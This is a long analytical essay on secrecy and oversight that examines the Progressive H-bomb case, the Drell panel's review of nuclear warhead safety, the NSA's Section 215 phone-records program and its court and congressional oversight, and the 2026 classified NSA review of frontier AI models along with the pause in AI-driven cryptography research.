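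### The magazine that described the hydrogen bomb

The debate over fallout never tested the born-secret rule directly, because people could discuss strontium-90 without publishing a bomb design. The test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a former Air Force pilot with some college physics, had never had access to secret weapons data. He worked from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons while doing little to protect the design.

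When the government saw a draft, it sued to stop publication, arguing that the born-secret rule covered the article. Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would limit the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

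That reasoning gives the government a large advantage, because almost any restriction looks justified if the possible harm is nuclear war and the judge does not ask closely how much the article raises the odds. Much of the evidence was also secret, and the magazine's editors did not have clearances, so they could not read parts of the case they had to answer.

The government's position collapsed over the next six months. A researcher working for the magazine's side found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the basic design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

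Morland was right about the main idea, that radiation from an ordinary atomic bomb compresses a separate package of hydrogen fuel. He got some details wrong and corrected them in a later issue. No public evidence shows that any country built a bomb with his help, though a government that had would be unlikely to say so.

The government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it applies to a private person's own work. The rule is still law, and a future judge could silence a writer as Warren's injunction silenced the magazine for half a year.

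### The safety of the weapons themselves

Outsiders could measure fallout and work out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb, but they could not tell whether a particular warhead might explode in a fire. This question became public in 1990 because people inside the program disagreed about it.

The dispute centered on two older weapons. The SRAM-A was a short-range nuclear missile on bombers that stood ready for takeoff, and the W79 was an artillery shell deployed in Europe. In February the directors of the nuclear weapons design laboratories raised safety concerns before a House Armed Services Committee panel. According to Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, and colleagues wrote to Energy Secretary James Watkins on May 3 about an independent review.

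On May 23 the directors told senators that the Air Force should take the SRAM-A missile off bombers on alert. They feared that a fire on a bomber could set off the missiles' explosives and scatter radioactive material, according to a *Washington Post* story in the Roanoke Times (1990). The Air Force replied that the missile was safe. The same day Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disputed the *Post*'s description of the W79 as defective, according to Stars and Stripes (1990). But on June 8 he ordered the SRAM-A off the bombers while studies continued, Stars and Stripes reported.

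The members of the House panel were Sidney Drell of Stanford University, who chaired it; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley. All three were physicists with long experience of secret work. They received classified briefings and reported that December. Their report had a secret section on particular weapons, and the public version was the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

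### What the Drell panel found

Safety engineers worry about two kinds of accident. In the worse one, a warhead produces a nuclear explosion. In the other, the ordinary explosive around its plutonium goes off and blows the plutonium into the air as a fine dust that people can inhale. This can contaminate about 100 square kilometers, and the panel cited cleanup estimates of at least half a billion dollars. If the warhead burns without exploding, the contaminated area is about 1 square kilometer.

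Since 1968 the rule had been that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion in an accident must be no more than one in a million. Modern warheads meet it with two electrical barriers, called strong links. One opens the way for the firing signal only after an operator enters a code, and the other only after the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. If each has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident, and the failures are independent, then:

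1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third part, the weak link, is essential for firing but breaks easily in a fire, before the barriers can fail.

Sandia National Laboratory had developed this system in 1972, but at the start of 1990 only 52 percent of the stockpile had it. The SRAM-A missile lacked it, and officials had heard concerns about the missile since 1974. Only 25 percent of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is far less likely to go off by accident. The panel estimated that ordinary high explosive could detonate after hitting something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind would need 1,200 to 1,300.

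The panel also reported that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown some earlier two-dimensional ones to be misleading. The risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than officials had believed. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel inferred from a separate report by Livermore physicist Ray Kidder that the problem was with artillery shells.

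The panel's hardest question concerned a new weapon, the W88 warhead on the Trident II submarine missile. Up to eight warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose fuel could detonate. Neither the warheads nor the motor used the safer materials. If a crane dropped a missile during loading, the motor might explode and set off the explosive in the warheads. Designers had made these choices in 1983 to preserve range, because insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, reducing their power, or losing perhaps 10 percent of the range. The panel could not say whether the design was safe enough, because nobody had collected the necessary data.

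Its broader complaint was that known problems had waited a decade or more for attention. It proposed that in any dispute officials should have to prove a weapon safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It also recommended "red teams", groups of experts from outside the design team who would look for dangers the designers had missed.

### What changed

Kidder credits the panel with a change in how the Navy loaded Trident II missiles. Under the new procedure, crews attached the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. This did not reduce the missile's range, and it removed the risk of the loading accident that had worried the panel.

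The panel had less influence on other changes. Cheney had removed the SRAM-A from alert bombers, and the government had begun modifying the artillery shells, before the panel reported. In September 1991 President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert and ordered the destruction of the W79 and other nuclear artillery shells, mainly because the Cold War was ending. Kidder's updated *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991) found that once these withdrawals were complete, only three types of missile warhead would lack insensitive explosive.

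The W88 was one of them, and it stayed as it was. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1992 that there was too little evidence to justify changing missile warheads or propellants. In 1993 another said that fitting the W88 with the safer explosive was not worth the more than $3 billion it would cost. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a paper for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, reports that Drell himself had come to think redesigning the warheads' nuclear parts for safety was unwarranted, given the harm to reliability and arms control.

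The Drell panel shared some weaknesses with the 1993 Skipjack panel. Its members were insiders, and the government controlled what they could see. Foster had run one of the laboratories, and according to von Hippel, safety was by then the laboratories' leading argument against a ban on nuclear tests. The panel urged ambitious research into safer designs without discussing what that would mean for a test ban.

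But this panel had several advantages. The laboratory directors and the Air Force had already disagreed in public, so members did not depend on one agency's account. The committee that had asked for the review also helped control the weapons budget. The public report gave figures and reasons that other experts could challenge, and Kidder did. He noted that the panel had largely overlooked an older Trident missile, which had the same safety problem and was deployed in far larger numbers. He also estimated that 10 to 20 nuclear tests would be enough to add both main safety features to the remaining warheads, and thought the panel's more ambitious designs would need many more.

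Federal law now requires the head of each nuclear weapons laboratory to use red teams in a yearly assessment of the stockpile. The Drell panel had wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to run the teams jointly, with unresolved disputes going directly to both secretaries.

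## The NSA phone-records program: a court and committees that were told

Anyone could measure fallout, but phone customers cannot tell when their company is sharing their calling records with the government. From 2006 to 2013 the NSA, which by 2026 also had a role in testing AI models, collected records of most Americans' calls. Outside the executive branch, almost no one knew except the phone companies, the judges of a secret court and some members of Congress. The judges and legislators had the power to stop the program, so it is a good test of whether telling them is enough.

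### What the NSA collected

The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch that could see classified documents. The program began in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone records in bulk without a court order. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was also intercepting some international calls and emails. The phone companies grew nervous about handing over records, so the government sought a court order that would compel them to do so.

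In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the NSA's phone-records program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant, because analysts could find an unknown terrorist's calls only if they already had everyone's.

Each day the companies sent the NSA the date, time, length and phone numbers of their customers' calls, including local ones. They did not send the content of calls, customers' names or the location of cell phones. The NSA kept the records for five years.

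### How analysts followed chains of contacts

An analyst started from one phone number, called a seed. One of 22 NSA officials first had to agree that reasonable suspicion linked it to a terrorist group. The software then listed every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those (the third).

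If each person has *n* contacts, and nobody shares any, the count grows as a power:

numbers reached at hop *k* = *n*^*k*

If each person has 100 contacts, the first hop reaches 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third 1,000,000. The first 100 might include the suspect's brother and dentist, but most of the million would never have heard of the suspect.

PCLOB assumed that each number had 75 contacts, which gives 5,625 numbers at the second hop and more than 420,000 at the third. The NSA used nearly 300 seeds in 2012. That year the court also approved an automatic system that copied everything within three hops of every approved seed into a separate database. The board estimated that this database could hold records involving over 120 million numbers, though the true total was probably lower because people share contacts and the chains from different seeds overlap. Analysts could search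 it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without reasonable suspicion about the number they were looking up, so the main safeguard no longer protected anyone whose number fell within three hops of a suspect.

### A court that heard one side

Congress created the surveillance court in 1978, after revelations that presidents had abused wiretapping in the name of national security. The chief justice picks its eleven members from sitting federal judges, and they take turns on duty in Washington. Only government lawyers argue before them, though the court's own legal staff check applications for flaws.

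Ordinary judges approve search warrants in the same way, but a person whose house the police search knows about it and can challenge the warrant later, while a target of secret surveillance almost never can. Former judges of the court told PCLOB that they were comfortable hearing one side on individual suspects, but would have made much better decisions about whole programs if they had heard opposing views.

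An opponent could have raised three objections to the 2006 application. Section 215 provided for the FBI to receive the records, but the order sent them to the NSA. Another law barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. It was also unclear whether Section 215 could make a company hand over records that did not exist yet. The government discussed none of these points in its legal memorandum. The memorandum was dated May 23, and Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application the next day, although the court's staff normally see a draft a week earlier.

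Howard gave no written reasons. The court renewed the program about every 90 days. In August 2013, after the program had leaked, a judge wrote the first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it.

### What the court learned in 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing about the agency's "alert list", which held nearly 18,000 phone numbers that interested analysts. Every day, NSA computers compared incoming phone records with the list. Officials had approved fewer than 2,000 of the numbers under the reasonable-suspicion rule. The NSA had built the list before the court was involved and had kept using it, although several officials had described the system differently in sworn statements to the court.

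The NSA said it had thought the court's rules covered only "archived" records, not those still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of how the system was built.

That admission is in some ways more worrying than a lie. A judge can catch a lying witness with good questions, but questions are little use if no witness knows the answer. Someone had to examine the software to find out, but the court's staff were lawyers.

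The NSA then reviewed the whole system and found another automated tool that broke the same rule. There had been other violations too. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realizing it. After the NSA changed its software and retrained people, two analysts searched using 280 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. In June 2009 the government reported that other agencies had been able to see search results that still contained information about Americans.

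Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV* describes Walton's order of March 2, 2009 as caustic in places. He wrote that the NSA's technology had never been "adequately designed to comply" with the rules and that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to follow them. But officials had sworn that the program was vital to national security, so he let the collection continue. The NSA needed the court's permission for each number it searched until September, when Walton let it approve searches itself again, under more detailed rules.

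Walton was a firm judge, and PCLOB found no significant intentional misuse of the records. But he wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program", and for more than two years the court had renewed the program on the basis of a false description.

### What members of Congress were offered

The intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers received the court's first order and the government's application. Committee rules may have prevented other members from reading them.

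Section 215 was due to expire, so Congress had to vote on extending it. In December 2009 the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a five-page paper about the program and encouraged them to show it to every member. Members could read it only in a secure room, for a limited time, and could not copy it or take their notes away.

The government supplied a similar paper in February 2011. The Senate Intelligence Committee let every senator read it, but the House Intelligence Committee did not offer it to the full House. The 2010 election had brought in more than 90 new House members, who were not in office when the government supplied the first paper. In May 2011 Congress extended Section 215 for another four years.

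A senator who read the paper in the secure room would have learned the main fact, that companies were handing over records of "substantially all" the calls they handled. But according to PCLOB, the paper contained no legal analysis. It left out that one search typically opened the records of thousands of people, and it mentioned compliance problems but gave no indication of what Walton had found. Members' personal staff could not get the necessary clearance, so most members had to judge the paper alone or ask the officials who had written it.

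The government later argued that Congress had approved its reading of the law by extending the law. The board rejected this argument, reasoning that members of Congress could not have adopted an interpretation that most of them had no fair chance to study.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and knew the details. Senate rules forbade him to describe the program, even in a speech on the Senate floor, and he could have lost his committee seat or been expelled for doing so. During the debate in May 2011, he warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. The warning was accurate, but listeners could not check it or take it to court.

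At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not explain why in public. Clapper apologized after the program leaked.

### Why outsiders could not sue

Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had meanwhile challenged a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The plaintiffs often spoke with people the government was likely to target, and some had flown abroad to talk in person instead.

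In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided in February 2013, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The majority held that they had not shown that the government had intercepted their conversations or was "certainly" about to, and that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance that might not be happening. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that interception was very likely and that courts had often accepted less than certainty.

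The majority denied that its ruling put the law beyond challenge. One of its reasons was that the government had to notify criminal defendants before using evidence from the surveillance against them. But PCLOB cites a later press report that the Justice Department had been reading this duty narrowly and had not told defendants when surveillance merely led investigators to other evidence.

Customers whose phone records the NSA was collecting were even worse off than these plaintiffs, because they did not know the program existed and the court's orders forbade the phone companies from telling them.

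### What changed after the leak

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, including a court order to Verizon's business division. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of that division, could now show that the NSA had its phone records, and it sued within a week.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges thought that if everyone's records were relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" set no limit. More than a dozen judges of the secret court had approved the program after hearing only the government. The appeals court did not order an immediate halt because Section 215 was about to expire.

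Even then, standing to sue depended on exactly what had leaked. That August another appeals court threw out an injunction against the program because the customers who had won it used Verizon Wireless, which the leaked surveillance order did not name.

Snowden's leak also gave PCLOB its first big subject. Congress had set up the board in its current form in 2007, but the board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, so it could not help in 2009. Its chairman took office a week before the leak.

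The intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 successes for their surveillance programs, 12 of which involved phone records. PCLOB examined those 12 in classified detail and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In most, the records duplicated what the FBI had learned in other ways. In five, they suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators some effort.

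One of the best-known examples was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier, and the FBI identified the sender, Najibullah Zazi, without the phone records. The NSA later used the records to find a previously unknown phone number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already suspected.

In the only case where the records arguably led to a new suspect, they connected a number in Somalia to Basaaly Moalin in San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, since his number had come up in other investigations. In 2020 an appeals court upheld Moalin's conviction but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. The judges had read the classified record and wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given of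 the program's importance to the case.

In January 2014 President Obama cut the chains from three hops to two. In the example where each number has 100 contacts, that reduces the reach of one search from 1,010,100 numbers to 10,100. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 then ended bulk collection from that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two hops of a court-approved number.

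In 2018 the NSA announced that, under the new system, it had received records it had no right to. It deleted everything it had collected under that system since 2015. It stopped using the system, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

### The government's defense

The program did have advantages over ordinary methods. Suppose a suspect, A, often calls an unknown number, B, and B often calls C, whom the NSA is already watching. A subpoena for A's records would show only the calls to B, and investigators might have no reason to look further. With everyone's records in one place, they could see the link from A to C at once. Subpoenas could also take days, and companies had to keep records for only 18 months.

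Rachel Brand, one of two PCLOB members who disagreed with its main conclusions, argued that seven quiet years did not prove such a database worthless, because its value might become clear only during a large plot. Robert Mueller, then FBI director, had testified that such records might have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. Brand also thought the government's reading of Section 215 was reasonable, and that the intrusion was small because analysts saw only numbers and almost all the records went unread.

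Her point about emergencies is fair, since rare events are a poor test of a precaution. But the same argument would justify collecting bank, travel or medical records in bulk. The board also looked for cases where speed or five years of call history had made a difference, and found none. As for privacy, the government could find the names behind the phone numbers through a directory or a subpoena.

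Brand's stronger point was that the government had reported its own violations to the court, and Walton had forced it to fix them, four years before Snowden's leak. The secret system had therefore worked to some extent in checking whether the NSA was following the rules, but it did much less to test whether the program was legal or useful. The court had never heard an opponent, and a board that might have checked the claims of success had no members for most of those years.

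One argument for keeping the program secret was that terrorists who knew about it might avoid the phone. Brand did not think a surveillance program's legal basis had to be public for the program to be legitimate. The rest of the board thought the government could keep its targets and methods secret while publishing its interpretation of any law that affected Americans generally. The majority's view seems right, and it is close to what the National Research Council had concluded about cryptography in 1996. Terrorists would have learned little from a legal opinion about the word "relevant" beyond what the 2006 debate over Section 215 had already suggested, although they would have learned more from an opinion that revealed the collection of everyone's records.

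### The board and the court's advisers in 2026

PCLOB can examine secret counterterrorism programs and publish its findings, but it cannot order an agency to stop one. Former member Travis LeBlanc explains in an interview with Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board also needs at least three of its five members to conduct business as a body.

In January 2025 the Trump administration fired the board's three Democrats, including Edward Felten, who had reviewed NIST's handling of Dual EC. LeBlanc and Felten sued, and that May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their dismissals were void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The dispute continued after his ruling, and James was still arguing for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (November 2026).

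By April 2026 the board had one member, Beth Williams, who served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board was still issuing staff reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 report on Section 702, which Wyden dismissed as a call for more warrantless spying on Americans. A staff report can still contain sound research, but with only one member, the board has nobody to write a dissent as Brand did.

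The surveillance court has better help than it had in 2006. The 2015 law requires it to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one unless the judge finds that inappropriate. An adviser can explain the technology or argue for privacy, which the phone companies' customers could not do. But the judge decides when to call on advisers, and they cannot appeal a ruling. An adviser would have struggled to find the alert list in 2009 without access to the NSA's system or to someone who understood it.

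The same law requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and release as much of them as it can. In 2026, that process was behind schedule. On November 28, Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the court's latest ruling on Section 702 was still secret while Congress weighed whether to renew that section.

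## Frontier AI in 2026: a classified review of privately built models

The NSA kept its phone-records database on its own computers, but in 2026 it gained influence over frontier AI models that private companies had built. By December, frontier AI in the United States was state-gated. The government could examine the most capable commercial models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company got them, and it had a say in which customers came next. It had once made a company withdraw two models from public use and had persuaded three companies to pause one line of research.

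OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still built, held and sold frontier AI models, so the technology was not state-only. No public evidence shows that the government had better models. On June 5 President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies with stronger models of their own would have had less need for industry's models.

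### What the June order did

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Much of it concerns defense against hackers. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's own computer systems and to help others, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get AI security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can pool the software flaws they find and decide which to patch first.

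In Section 3, the White House told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can volunteer to have a model assessed, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help the government choose those partners. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

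The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public does. A university researcher who is not a partner may therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep the powers they already had, including export controls. The last two sections make AI-enabled hacking a priority for federal prosecutors, leave agencies to pay for the work from existing funds, and prevent anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government.

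The test measures only hacking, so a model that hacked poorly would score below the threshold even if it often deceived its users or posed other dangers. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a policy shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

The government already had a civilian testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which tested companies' models before release under voluntary agreements and published some of its assessments. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites news reports that, within days of the order, the administration asked the center to stop publishing them. Hickok, who runs an AI policy nonprofit, calls this censorship. Her account is second-hand and does not show whether the center complied.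 If it did, outsiders lost the government's only regular public reports on these models just as the NSA was starting to produce secret ones.

### The June 12 directive

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a mandatory directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. As a result, Anthropic suspended public access worldwide to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never used to restrict access to an AI model. The fullest account of these events is a complaint that the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) filed in a later lawsuit.

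The complaint gives only one side's case, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced hacking abilities. Access to Mythos 5 was restored first to a limited group of "trusted partners". The government has not named them or explained how it chose them. On June 30, after 18 days, the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

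Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to distribute its most advanced models only to partners the government had vetted. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the filer believes but cannot yet prove. The claim fits with Forlini's report in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had also given the government early access to a model.

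It is hard to say how voluntary this was. The Mondaq commentary suggests that companies may feel almost obliged to take part, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Anthropic's 90 minutes would have made that risk clear to its competitors. But the companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that technology companies were proposing ideas that would keep their federal contracts coming.

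### The unpublished framework

On July 14 the White House announced that the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, had started work, but it named no participating companies. Officials did not publish the framework for reviewing models, which they finished by their August 1 deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official as saying the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone simply because it was unclassified.

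Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, and that the companies agreed to it. Smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, mostly did not see it.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

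- It covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the review, companies must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does.
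- Several offices take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. It also means the review would usually begin after the company's staff had been using the model for some time.

The exclusion of open models matters to outside researchers because they can study these models without anyone's permission. The exclusion may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day after the meeting that officials were considering changing it.

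Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The term went further than the public evidence at the time, because a license is a legal requirement and the government had said only that it was reviewing models. Reports in December made Conner's description look more accurate.

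By then Trump had also chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". This put another part of AI policy under an official who oversees the NSA and other intelligence agencies, which work mostly in secret.

### The pause in cryptography research

For a while, AI companies published the weaknesses their models found in ciphers. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a version of AES, the successor to DES, with fewer rounds than the real cipher, and neither attack threatened any system in use.

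Outsiders could check this work. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup and harder to confirm. A computer-checkable proof helps, but a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem matches the intended claim.

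Later findings stayed secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

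The NSA asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). OpenAI had also paused. The public learned of the request on December 3 from *The New York Times*, which reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

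The day before, the government had issued two hard-to-reconcile warnings about AI discoveries in cryptography. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right if the danger is serious but some way off. Investors could not tell, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

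On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

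The companies did not name any affected algorithms, so nobody outside could check either reassurance. The only evidence they offered was indirect. Both were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which suggests they did not think the weaknesses were trivial, since they were spending money to move sooner.

They did not mention a pause in their statement, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

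### The proposed rules and the objections

The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions. According to Geo News, it had sent companies draft rules that would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The rules would also give the NSA the first look at any significant findings and require companies to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

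These would be the tightest US controls on cryptography since the export restrictions of the 1990s. The review of papers that followed the fight over DES was voluntary, so academics could ignore it and publish, but an AI company's employees cannot use its unreleased models for work the company has agreed to stop.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The history of public-key cryptography supports him, since outsiders found GCHQ's methods within a few years. Reuters's sources also said that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause cut the American lead by about two thirds.

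The government could classify the work of non-American researchers and then forbid them to see it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so the companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve classified research for American staff.

Soghoian also objected to the choice of agency. The NSA both protects communications and breaks into them, and Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that sees a weakness in a cipher first could warn everyone who uses the cipher, or it could secretly exploit the weakness. Dual EC, a random-number generator with a probable NSA trapdoor, gives outsiders a reason to worry about secret exploitation.

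OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, defended the government on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called encryption a special case and said that deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job. He has a point, because a company has no democratic mandate to decide when the world's banks should learn that their ciphers are failing. But this better justifies government control over the timing of disclosure than stopping the research.

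### Models rejected in private

The most important claim in VandeHei's December 6 report went beyond cryptography. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He thought this was in some ways like a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei does not name the models or his sources, or explain what "rejected" meant in practice. The companies may have delayed, changed or dropped the models. The two that Anthropic withdrew in June may be among them. His report is weak evidence for any particular decision, but it fits with the June directive and the pause in cryptography research.

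If he is right, the review worked as a licensing system, whatever the order specified about licenses. A company could in theory have ignored a rejection, but the events of June 12 would have discouraged it. VandeHei approved of the arrangement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". It may be, since a model that could help criminals break into hospitals should not go on sale unchanged. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA stopped dangerous models, stopped harmless ones or let dangerous ones through, because they do not know which models it examined.

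### What the courts could see

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms on which companies took part, the names of the trusted partners and the government's legal authority for the program. It did not ask for the classified test or its threshold. It sued on September 1 after getting no documents.

The government had agreed in September to some kind of deal, possibly a schedule, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it declined to produce the key documents. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The accompanying index lists them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds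 All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | Classified; covered by another secrecy law; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | Classified; covered by another secrecy law; confidential business information |

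The listed messages span twelve weeks, so officials were clearing partners about once every three days. The earliest dates from before the framework existed, when the export controls on Anthropic were still in force. The only record the government offered on its legal authority was a draft written before Trump signed the order.

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with events in August, when a White House official implied that it was unclassified and other officials went through it with a roomful of companies. Perhaps the official was careless, or only part of the document is classified, or somebody classified it later. A judge can ask which of these is true and read the seven pages in private. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims.

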